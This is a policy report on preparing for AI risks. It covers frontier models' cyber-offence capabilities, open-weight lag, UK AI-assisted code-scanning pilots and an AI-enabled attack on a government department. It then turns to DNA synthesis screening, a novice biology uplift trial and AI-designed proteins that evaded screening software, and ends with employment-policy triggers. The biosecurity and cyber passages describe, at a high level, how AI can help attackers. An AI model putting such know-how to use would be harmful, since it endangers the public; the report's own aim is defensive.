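GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. Irregular's results make it unlikely that the jump on Zero Energy is a quirk of one simulated network. They also show that some targets were still beyond both models.

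### How far behind open-weight models are

Safeguards on closed models stop mattering once someone publishes an open-weight model with the same skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

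The two ends of the estimate come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched the best closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusts the range result less because it has fewer ranges than tasks. The true gap may be slightly smaller, because AISI made no special effort to optimize the open models' performance.

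If the estimate also held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between early August and early November 2026. But AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Defenders might have had more than seven months, but they could not plan on it, because anyone who relied in 2025 on a gap of at least six months would have been wrong by the following summer.

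Open models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, an attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a somewhat weaker open model. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model, so a low success rate would be less of an obstacle.

### How much defenders can repair in that time

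Suppose that defenders close 20% of the remaining flaws each month. The share still open after *t* months is then 0.8^*t*. Of the 129,000 flaws that Glasswing partners found, about 53,000 (41%) would still be open after four months and about 27,000 (21%) after seven.

Faster repair would help more than a longer buffer. If defenders fixed 40% of the remaining flaws each month, 13% would be left after four months, compared with 21% after seven months at the slower rate.

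The 20% rate is an assumption. It means the average flaw stays open for four or five months, which is longer than some measured times. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks put the industry average for installing a patch at 55 days, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). Narayan, the British AI minister, said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time for fixing weaknesses the government had identified from 50 days to eight. But such averages normally cover only flaws that somebody knows about and can fix.

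Many organisations also have systems they cannot patch. If 10% of the flaws are in these systems, the share still open after *t* months is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8^*t*. That is 47% after four months and 29% after seven, and it never falls below 10% however long the buffer lasts.

The number of known flaws keeps growing. In two months, Palo Alto's automated system, NOVA, found 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects, and only 85 matched existing public records. Outsiders can't check these figures because the company has not named any of the affected projects. If the figures are roughly right, most of the flaws that a better model could find were still unknown to the code's maintainers.

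A published patch also gives attackers a strong hint about where the flaw was, and finding it that way takes much less skill than discovering it from scratch. Organisations that install patches late may be in more danger after a flaw is discovered than before. A single flaw in a widely used software component also exposes every program built on it. NOVA found 1,280 flaws in such components and 4,141 cases in which another program was exposed to one. One repair can therefore protect several programs, but only after the owners of each program install it.

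### What the British pilots found

The British government tried AI-assisted repair on its own code in a month-long pilot and published the results in June 2026. Teams from nine public bodies met weekly to scan code that the government had already made public. They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on AI use, or about £32 per finding, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The cost excludes the salaries of the people who checked the results.

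The teams got the best results by giving models small, well-defined jobs. One team passed each piece of code through six AI agents in sequence, each challenging the previous agent's conclusion, and then a person checked what was left. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup protection was in place. Without such filters, the agents flagged possible flaws much faster than people could verify them.

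In a well-designed scanning system, many frontier and near-frontier models did about equally well at scanning code. Defenders who weren't invited to join Glasswing can therefore use other models to find many of the same flaws. Attackers can too, so restricting Mythos Preview protects less than its test scores suggest.

ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* reports that Chris Nesbitt-Smith, a researcher at ControlPlane, used ordinary Claude models to examine 349 public-sector codebases and found problems in two-thirds of them. He called the mistakes "daft stuff". One agency had left a working login credential in its published code for 18 months. It fixed the problem within 20 minutes of his report, so in that case noticing the mistake took much longer than fixing it.

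By the end of the year, the government had run two pilots across 18 departments. The pilots identified and helped to fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories, according to *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026). Some of those vulnerabilities may remain unfixed. A government spokesperson quoted in CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* said only that departments had fixed all the critical weaknesses and had found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

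The pilots are good evidence that AI can cheaply find real flaws in code the government owns and can change. They are weaker evidence about old systems, since the first pilot covered only public code and left closed code for the next phase. Nesbitt-Smith's results, which ITPro reported in November, also suggest that many simple mistakes remained after the first pilot.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

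On the night of 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions detected an attempt to break into its systems. The department pays pensions and benefits to millions of people and has the government's largest budget. It took a range of services offline as a precaution and confirmed two days later that it had been deliberately attacked. Pylas (2026) reported in *U.K.’s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* that pensions and benefits continued to arrive, and that the department said it had no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal details.

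Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said the government was confirming that the attack was AI-enabled, but his office used his earlier, more cautious wording that day. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) notes that Burnham did not explain whether AI had assisted human hackers or carried out the attack itself. The online services were still down on 1 December.

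The evidence doesn't show that defenders had run out of time to prepare when the attack came, less than eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The government has not identified the attackers, their tools or the weakness they used, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* points out that its assessment is not a completed forensic finding.

The NCSC's account of other recent attacks points to a different explanation. It had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations reported more of them in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the rise may come from organisations getting better at recognising and reporting them. But the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent without giving them any ability that ordinary attackers lacked. Defenders' time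 to prepare for attacks like these had ended long before Mythos Preview existed.

Even so, the department's response shows the value of preparing for an attack that gets through. Payments continued while the online services were down, and the department promised not to penalise claimants who missed appointments or could not update their details because of the attack. Both measures protected the public even though nobody knew which model the attackers had used, or whether they had used one.

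### When old systems cannot be patched

In some respects AI helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders can examine their own source code, fix mistakes before they release a program, and protect all its users with one fix. In her article, Toner also mentions the argument that defenders can use the newest models against attackers who have only older ones, and she thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. In Britain's pilots, however, the strongest model had little advantage over slightly weaker ones, and defenders were short of people to check and fix what the models found.

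Attackers have less work to do than defenders. A false alarm wastes an attacker's time, but a faulty repair can interrupt pension payments, so defenders have to check each finding and test each change before they install it. An attacker may also need only one unrepaired flaw. AI makes flaws easier for both sides to find, but so far it has done less to speed up testing and approval.

The difference is greatest for old systems, whose makers may no longer produce patches and whose code nobody may dare to change. If a model finds a new flaw in such a system, an attacker can use it to get in, but the defender may have no way to fix it. Haigh advises taking old systems offline if their owners can't scan, patch or monitor them properly. For systems that stay online, he wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. The government's average, even after improving, is eight days.

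A ministry can make the system that pays pensions harder for attackers to reach, even if it can't switch it off. Haigh recommends removing internet access wherever a service doesn't need it, practising how to isolate an infected system while essential services continue, and keeping tested backups. He acknowledges that this advice isn't new. The measures help protect against flaws that nobody has found yet and so can't be patched.

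Anthropic makes a similar argument for software in general. It used Claude to examine 25 open-source projects for code that was needlessly exposed to outsiders, rather than for individual flaws. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes the result for OpenSSH, which many organisations use for secure remote access. After Anthropic's report, OpenSSH's maintainers put about 20% of the code out of reach of anyone who had not logged in. Any unknown flaws in that code are now harder to exploit, whichever model finds them. Old systems that nobody dares to change won't benefit directly, but their owners can put a well-maintained program between them and the internet.

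These measures give the owner time to replace the system. If a replacement takes 36 months and the buffer is four to seven months, work has to begin 29 to 32 months before a closed model first has the dangerous capability. An announcement like the one in April comes far too late. Ministries would have to start based on a forecast, or because the system is already unsafe, which is often easier to justify. The British government has set aside another £24 million after the pilots, but the money is for AI-based defences, so departments will have to use other funds to replace old systems.

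## Screening of DNA orders

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs physical materials, whereas a hacker needs little more than a computer. Those materials may include synthetic DNA, which biologists order online from companies that make it to specification. Many of these companies screen their orders, and they do it the same way whether the customer learned biology from an AI model or a textbook, so the screening doesn't depend on AI developers behaving well.

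### Two checks and many suppliers

Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, describes the screening process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, its staff look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before they decide whether to make the DNA. They need this second check because a vaccine laboratory can have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

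Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that the price of DNA kept falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed, because a well-paid employee has to investigate each near match. A supplier that skips screening can therefore undercut the others, and its advantage grows as DNA gets cheaper.

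Such a supplier also weakens everyone else's protection. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen and that each of them catches 90% of dangerous orders. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes 2030 targets close to these for the funder Sentinel Bio. Screening then stops 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of dangerous orders sent to a random supplier, and 28% get through. If the remaining suppliers screened equally well, 10% would get through. If instead the original 80% had perfect software and the rest still didn't screen, 20% would get through. In this example, recruiting the last suppliers therefore helps more than improving the software.

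The 28% is also the chance of success for a buyer who gets only one try. With five independent tries and no consequences for failing, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.72^5, or 81%. If the first supplier to catch an order reports it and the authorities stop the buyer from trying again, the chance stays at 28%. Screening doesn't stop a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen, which is why Monrad and colleagues also want to keep that information hard to find.

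### What the law requires in late 2026

The US health department's screening guidance covers all DNA suppliers but is voluntary. It also recommends checks by makers of benchtop synthesisers, which produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* from ASPR, the department's emergency preparedness office. In April 2024 the White House went further and required recipients of federal research money to buy from suppliers that followed its screening framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A year later President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

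The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, sets out the main duties:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers.
- Certified suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
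- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the software and the suppliers. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance.

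These duties apply in full only from October 2027, and they don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both kinds of customer may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to start. Gronvall also worries about the many benchtop machines already in use, 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, citing the journal *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back but doesn't require it. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but thinks the minimum length leaves a loophole.

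Congress could extend the duties to all gene synthesis providers. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes S. 3741, a January 2026 bill that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require every provider to screen. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress for compulsory screening and record-keeping. Their support costs the AI companies little, because they would not have to pay for the screening. DNA manufacturers would have to pay, but FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) notes that leaders of American manufacturers also signed.

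The European Commission has proposed a biotechnology law that includes screening, as the advocacy group ARI (2026) noted in January. The proposal binds nobody until the European Parliament and the member governments adopt it. The British government published guidance in 2024 that asks suppliers to screen, but they are free to ignore it. The EU and Britain therefore still seem to rely mainly on voluntary screening.

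In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that requirements for access to the American market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty. A European supplier that wants to sell to federally funded American laboratories will need certification. This gives large exporters a good reason to screen, but doesn't affect small suppliers with only local customers.

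### How much AI helps a novice

Stricter screening is proposed partly out of fear that AI will let untrained people do what only specialists could do before. An organiser of a later laboratory trial recalled for METR (2026) that, by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Answering questions is much easier than getting an experiment to work, so the trial tested whether AI helped novices in a real laboratory.

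*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs), with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus.

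The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five without AI (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order, so the result is weak evidence about which group was better off. At the two ends of the 95% confidence interval, AI cuts the success rate to about a quarter or multiplies it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and its members tended to get further through the steps even when they didn't finish. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold for a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to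 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about what a would-be attacker could do. The participants got a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, which made their work easier than a real project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and an attacker might practise for much longer.

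It also can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a new analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, the original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could work, partly because the models gave bad advice, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The success rate for the practical part could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

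A lack of practical skill may have held people back less than the first results suggested. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and they expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. That is plausible but needs testing, because a novice may still be unable to carry out better advice.

Anthropic has had to judge its models without such a trial. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, it treated its models as having reached its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not the one for novel weapons. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is Anthropic's own assessment. It doesn't contradict the trial, which tested older models and novices without a team's support.

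Governments don't have to know how capable AI will become before they act on screening DNA orders. Scientists have known for more than 20 years that viruses can be rebuilt from synthetic DNA, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* points out. Some trained people could already misuse synthetic DNA, so screening would be worth having even if AI progress stopped tomorrow.

### How AI can make screening out of date

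Screening works regardless of which model a customer used, but how well it works depends on what AI can design. Software that looks for resemblance to known threats works best against known weapons. Gammack warns that it becomes less reliable when AI can redesign a sequence to look different but keep its dangerous function.

A team led by Microsoft researchers found that AI design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that widely used screening software did not reliably catch (Wittmann et al., *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*, 2025). The team then worked with the software's makers to patch it, and the patched software caught, on average, about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to still work.

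The team did the study on computers and made none of the proteins, so it does not show how many would have been dangerous. The 97% figure applies only to the design tools of that time. Newer tools may open new gaps, so the software's makers will need to test it again.

The researchers borrowed their approach to disclosure from cybersecurity. They told governments and the industry about the problem and spent months fixing it before they published. They left sensitive details out of the publication and gave them to an international biosecurity organisation, which vets the people who ask for access. This gave defenders some time to prepare, as they had with Claude Mythos Preview, though here there were far fewer programs to repair.

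American officials want screening to look at what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. A federal standard was due to make that change on 13 October 2026. Eleven days earlier, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the guidance that suppliers needed had not appeared. The November policy makes NIST responsible for maintaining the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them. NIST will also send test orders to see what suppliers miss.

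NIST can update the technical standard without changing the duty to screen, much as the European Commission can update its compute threshold. But NIST's work depends on available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the money will come in time. The policy itself needs a review only every four years. NTI wants Congress to require a review of the rules every two years and to have NIST test software against AI-designed sequences.

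### Defences that don't need to recognise the threat

Screening can't stop a natural outbreak, and Gronvall notes that people can alter DNA without ordering it from a supplier. She would spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which help wherever a disease comes from. Three other defences can work before anyone has identified the germ or developed a vaccine.

Wastewater monitoring looks for germs in sewage, so it can pick up infections in people who never see a doctor. The usual tests look for particular germs and would miss a new one. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything unfamiliar that is spreading. This costs more, and a rare germ is hard to find among everything else in sewage. If infections double every four days, a government that acts on a warning 12 days earlier faces an eighth as many infections.

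Ventilation and filters remove airborne germs from indoor air, and ultraviolet light kills them. In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus people breathe in is roughly inversely proportional to the supply of clean air. If *D* is the expected number of infectious doses a person inhales, the risk of infection is 1 − *e*^(−*D*). Tripling the clean air cuts *D* to a third, so a 30% risk falls to about 11%. These methods work equally well whether or not AI helped design the virus, but they help less when people stand close together and don't protect against diseases that spread by other routes.

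Respirators, close-fitting masks that filter the air, protect people wherever they go, provided they fit well and people wear them. Reusable ones are better for stockpiling than disposable ones because they last longer. Nurses, power-station staff and delivery drivers need them most urgently, because other people depend on them to keep working.

| | Main costs | Coverage | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
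| DNA screening | Staff time, delayed and refused orders | Recognised threats, at suppliers that screen | About 11 months for the new American policy |
| Wastewater sequencing | Regular sampling and laboratory work | Germs that reach the sewers of places that take part | Months where sampling already exists |
| Indoor air cleaning | Equipment, power and upkeep in every building | Airborne germs in treated rooms | Days for portable filters, years for most buildings |
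| Respirators | Stockpiles and replacements | Airborne germs, for people who wear them | Days from a local stockpile, much longer without one |

Screening is probably the cheapest of the four for a whole country, since it involves relatively few companies, and the only one that can prevent an attack. The others cost more but still help when screening fails. They also work better together. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others. If cleaner air prevents 30% of those infections and respirators prevent half of the rest, the number falls to 2.5 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. With cleaner air alone it would be 1.75, and with respirators alone 1.25, so the outbreak would keep growing. (These percentages are only an illustration, and the real ones depend on the disease and on how people behave.)

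Air cleaning is the easiest of the three to justify if no attack ever comes, because it also reduces colds, flu and exposure to smoke. It also takes the longest to install widely. A government can hand out stored respirators in the first week of an outbreak, but it can't refit its schools and hospitals that quickly. It could start with the buildings it already plans to renovate, where better ventilation costs less to add.

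## Employment policies set by the pace of change

Help for people who lose their jobs to AI can wait for signs in the labour market, as Sarma and colleagues argued. By contrast, refitting schools with better ventilation takes years, so a government has to begin before it knows whether an outbreak will come. A government that waits to help workers still has to choose which statistics to watch and be able to pay people soon after those statistics change.

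Anthropic and OpenAI have both published economic proposals in which support grows with the disruption. Both companies sell the technology that would cause it.

### Anthropic's ideas for three speeds

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collects nine policy ideas, mostly from outside economists and policy specialists, and sorts them by how much economic disruption would justify each one. It does not forecast how fast AI will change the economy.

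Four of the ideas are meant for almost any scenario. Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass would pay employers $10,000 a year to create formal trainee positions, using money that now subsidises higher education. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, wants to change how the American tax code treats training. A company can deduct the whole cost of an AI system at once but faces limits on deductions for staff training. The other two ideas are to close corporate tax loopholes and to speed up permits for data centres and power lines.

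Two more policies are for moderate disruption, in which wages fall and many people lose their jobs. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning outline a programme modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped American workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It could start at about $700 million a year and grow or shrink with the number of people displaced. It would have to grow a lot, because one percentage point of American unemployment is about 1.7 million people, and $700 million is roughly $410 for each of them.

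The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood propose studying taxes on AI use. A government could tax tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for what their models process. This tax might work while people are still the main consumers. If AI systems came to consume much of the economy's resources, a tax on computing hardware might raise more, though it would discourage investment.

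For fast disruption, Anthropic lists public investment funds that own stakes in AI, a value-added tax for the United States, and a low annual tax on business wealth. These ideas address the problem that when income shifts from wages to capital taxed at a lower rate, tax revenue can lag behind income even as more people need support. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers get 60 and owners of capital get 40. If it taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%, it collects 24. If AI raises total income to 110 but the workers' share falls to half, it collects 24.75. Income has grown by 10%, but revenue has grown by only about 3%.

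Anthropic would gain from the faster permits it proposes for almost every scenario, but it also wants governments to study taxes that would reduce its profits. Four of the economists it quotes (Korinek, Ioana Marinescu, John Horton and Tyler Cowen) sit on its Economic Advisory Council, so their approval is not much of an independent check.

The paper also gives a government no way to tell which of the three scenarios it is in.

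### Unemployment rates for each tier

Anthropic (2026) filled that gap in June with a framework for the United States that uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all Americans, training grants, wage insurance, tax credits for companies that move staff into new roles instead of dismissing them |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for the worst-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out or who cannot find a first job |
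| Above any past peak | Lasting income support, and possibly new taxes, a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and public funds that own AI shares |

Anthropic designed these measures for AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year. It says they are meant to buy time, so that people can judge at each tier whether they need the next one. At around 10% unemployment, it would also support rules on how quickly companies displace workers, provided the rules apply to every company. It lists possible measures for the highest tier but says it isn't ready to advocate any of them.

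The investment accounts have to start early because they grow slowly. At 5% a year, $1,000 paid in at birth becomes about $2,400 by the age of 18. The same sum given to a worker who loses her job three years later would have grown to less than $1,160 by then. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near future, so they are a preparation for the top tier.

Wage insurance would help sooner. The government tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. If it covers half the difference, someone who goes from $60,000 to $45,000 gets $7,500 a year. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, studied a version open only to workers above a certain age. They linked applications for trade assistance to employment records and compared people on either side of the age limit, who should be alike in most other ways.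 The design is strong, but its results apply mainly to workers near the age limit who had lost their jobs to trade. Anthropic reads the American evidence as showing that wage insurance pays for itself, because people claim less in unemployment benefits and pay more income tax. It adds that studies from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

Some tools for the lower tiers could do harm in the highest one. A tax credit for keeping staff makes sense if demand for human work will soon recover. If it won't, the credit ties people's incomes even more closely to jobs that are disappearing. Anthropic expects to phase out some of the early measures in that case. But a temporary slump and a permanent one can produce the same unemployment rate for a year or two, so a government can't rely on the rate alone to decide when to switch.

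Anthropic's newer economic scenarios don't help much with such decisions. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company's model calculates output only from what AI lets the economy produce, without accounting for whether people who have lost their incomes can still buy it. The model also leaves out policy responses. Anthropic itself calls it a "stark simplification". In June the company announced an initial $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy, according to Fortune (2026). The field needs the money, but independent assessments may become harder to find if AI companies pay for much of the research.

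### OpenAI's industrial policy

OpenAI assumes faster progress. Its announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), says the world is moving towards superintelligence and that "incremental policy updates won't be enough". OpenAI released the accompanying 13-page document in April 2026 and calls its ideas early and exploratory. By June it had received more than 400 responses.

About half of the proposals summarised in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* concern the economy. OpenAI proposes making benefits such as health insurance and pensions independent of the employer, and creating more jobs in care and education. It also wants companies to share productivity gains with their staff through higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed trials of a 32-hour week.

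According to Angelo (2026), governments would pay for public programmes by shifting taxes from labour to capital, partly through higher taxes on corporate income. A national wealth fund, started partly with money from AI companies, would give every citizen a share of the growth.

A government fund that holds shares in AI companies pays out most if those companies become extremely profitable, which is also when workers are most likely to need the money. It does badly if AI progress stalls after the government has bought shares at a high price. The fund therefore insures against rapid AI progress but isn't a low-regret measure. The government would also lose money whenever it restrained the companies, which might make it less willing to regulate them.

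OpenAI's "adaptive safety nets" come closest to the Thames method. Governments would first make existing programmes such as unemployment insurance and food aid work at a large scale. They would then define extra cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically once disruption from AI passes set thresholds. The summary doesn't specify the thresholds. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* applies the same idea to revenue, suggesting that tax rates or the formulas for citizens' dividends could adjust as conditions change.

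*Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, from the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, finds a solid foundation in these redistributive ideas but notes that OpenAI has an existential financial interest in the widespread use of AI. It objects in particular to the scope of the temporary help OpenAI suggested, which would go to workers hit by "industry-specific displacement". Searchlight thinks Congress should help everyone who loses a job.

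### How an automatic trigger works

The best-known automatic trigger for economic support is the Sahm rule, named after the economist Claudia Sahm. Under the rule, support starts when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value of the previous twelve months. If the low was 4.0%, support starts when the average reaches 4.5%.

Suppose unemployment has been steady at 4.0% and then rises by 0.2 points a month. In the third month it reaches 4.6%, but the three-month average is 4.4%. In the fourth month the average reaches 4.6% and the payments start. Using the average delays the payments by a month here, but it prevents false alarms. If unemployment jumped to 4.9% for one month because of a strike or a hurricane and then fell back, the average would peak at 4.3% and the payments would not start.

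The Sahm rule can't detect a slow rise. If unemployment climbs steadily by 0.4 points a year, it is never 0.5 points above its recent low, even though it goes from 4% to 6% in five years. A fixed level such as Anthropic's 10% will eventually detect a slow rise, but often very late. If unemployment rises from 4% by 0.1 points a month, the Sahm rule starts a measure after six months, and the 10% trigger after five years. A government could use both, with the Sahm rule for sudden rises and a series of fixed levels, well below 10%, for gradual ones.

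Since 1970, the US Extended Benefits program has automatically lengthened unemployment insurance payments in states with high unemployment. Anthropic notes in its framework that the program can start late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests considering an automatic extension that works the same way in every state.

A trigger also depends on the state's ability to pay claims quickly. During the pandemic, many states processed claims on old computer systems that could not handle the volume. They took months to introduce the emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars wrongly. If a state needs four months to change its software, a rule that reacts two months sooner still leaves people without money for months. The American workers' rights group NELP (2026) argues that policymakers can prepare unemployment insurance for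 the next downturn without knowing how many people AI will displace.

### What a national rate can miss

The most discussed evidence on AI and jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which analyzed records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. This gap had widened steadily since the first version of the study in August 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

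The 19% is a difference between two groups, so part of it can come from growth in the less exposed jobs. It doesn't mean a fifth of the young people in exposed jobs were dismissed.

Even if it did mean that, the national unemployment rate would hardly change. If young people in exposed occupations make up 2% of the labour force, 19% of them lose their jobs, and none of them finds other work, national unemployment rises by about 0.4 percentage points. Spread over the three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, that is about 0.1 points a year, a fifth of the rise needed to trigger the Sahm rule. But some of these people would take other jobs or go back to university, and others would stop looking for work, so the official rate would not count them as unemployed.

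Unemployment insurance would miss many of them too, because it is for people who have lost a job and generally pays nothing to a graduate who has never had one. Anthropic's framework includes payments for people who can't find a first job, but only in the tier for about 10% unemployment. The group with the best evidence of harm so far would therefore have to wait until unemployment reached the level of a severe national recession.

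A government could set a separate trigger for young workers in exposed occupations, but small groups are harder to measure accurately. A survey's margin of error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the sample size. If the national rate is accurate to within 0.2 points, the rate for a group a fiftieth of the size is accurate only to within about 1.4 points, and a trigger of 0.5 points would often go off by chance. Officials could require a larger rise or average over a longer period, but either would delay the trigger.

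Payroll records are much larger than surveys and avoid most of this problem. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already publishes indicators based on them, and the lab thinks particular segments of the labour market can give early warning for the whole economy. But the records belong to a private company, ADP, and a law that starts payments when ADP's figures fall would need a guarantee that the company keeps supplying them. Anthropic's framework recommends reporting requirements for AI companies and the firms that use AI, and more money for government statistics. Both would reduce dependence on what any one company chooses to share.

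### Whether AI caused the gap

Brookings, an American research institute, describes the Stanford study as one of several that combine employment records with a measure of each occupation's exposure to AI. Such studies can show whether employment and exposure are correlated, but they can't rule out that something else affected the same occupations at the same time.

Interest rates are one possible cause. Google economists suggested them soon after the first version of the Stanford study appeared, Fortune (2026) reported, although the Stanford team had tried to control for other economic shocks. In a February 2026 follow-up, the team examined interest rates more closely and still found effects of AI in some vulnerable fields. But the team now dated the start of those effects to anywhere from 2022 to 2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026).

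The Harvard economist David Deming suspects that remote work has reduced junior hiring. He points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the decline seems to have begun about six months before ChatGPT existed. In an analysis that supports his view, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done remotely. It also found that unemployment among young graduates rose as remote jobs became more common after the pandemic, and that AI did not explain the rise. The two explanations are hard to separate because much remote work is done on a computer, and language models can help with that work too.

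AI is also an unlikely cause of the early decline because few companies were using it then. Employ America, a research and advocacy group, notes that only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI, and that recent graduates had been losing ground to other workers for years before that. This objection is weaker for 2025 and 2026, because more firms had adopted AI by then. The Census survey counts firms, so it doesn't show how many workers use AI or how much of their work it does.

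The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* compares young people with and without degrees. Graduates are considerably more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, but unemployment has risen in both groups over the past three years. The institute concludes that AI is probably not the cause of the weakening labour market. In another part of the series, it identifies a low hiring rate as a major cause, which hurts newcomers in every occupation.

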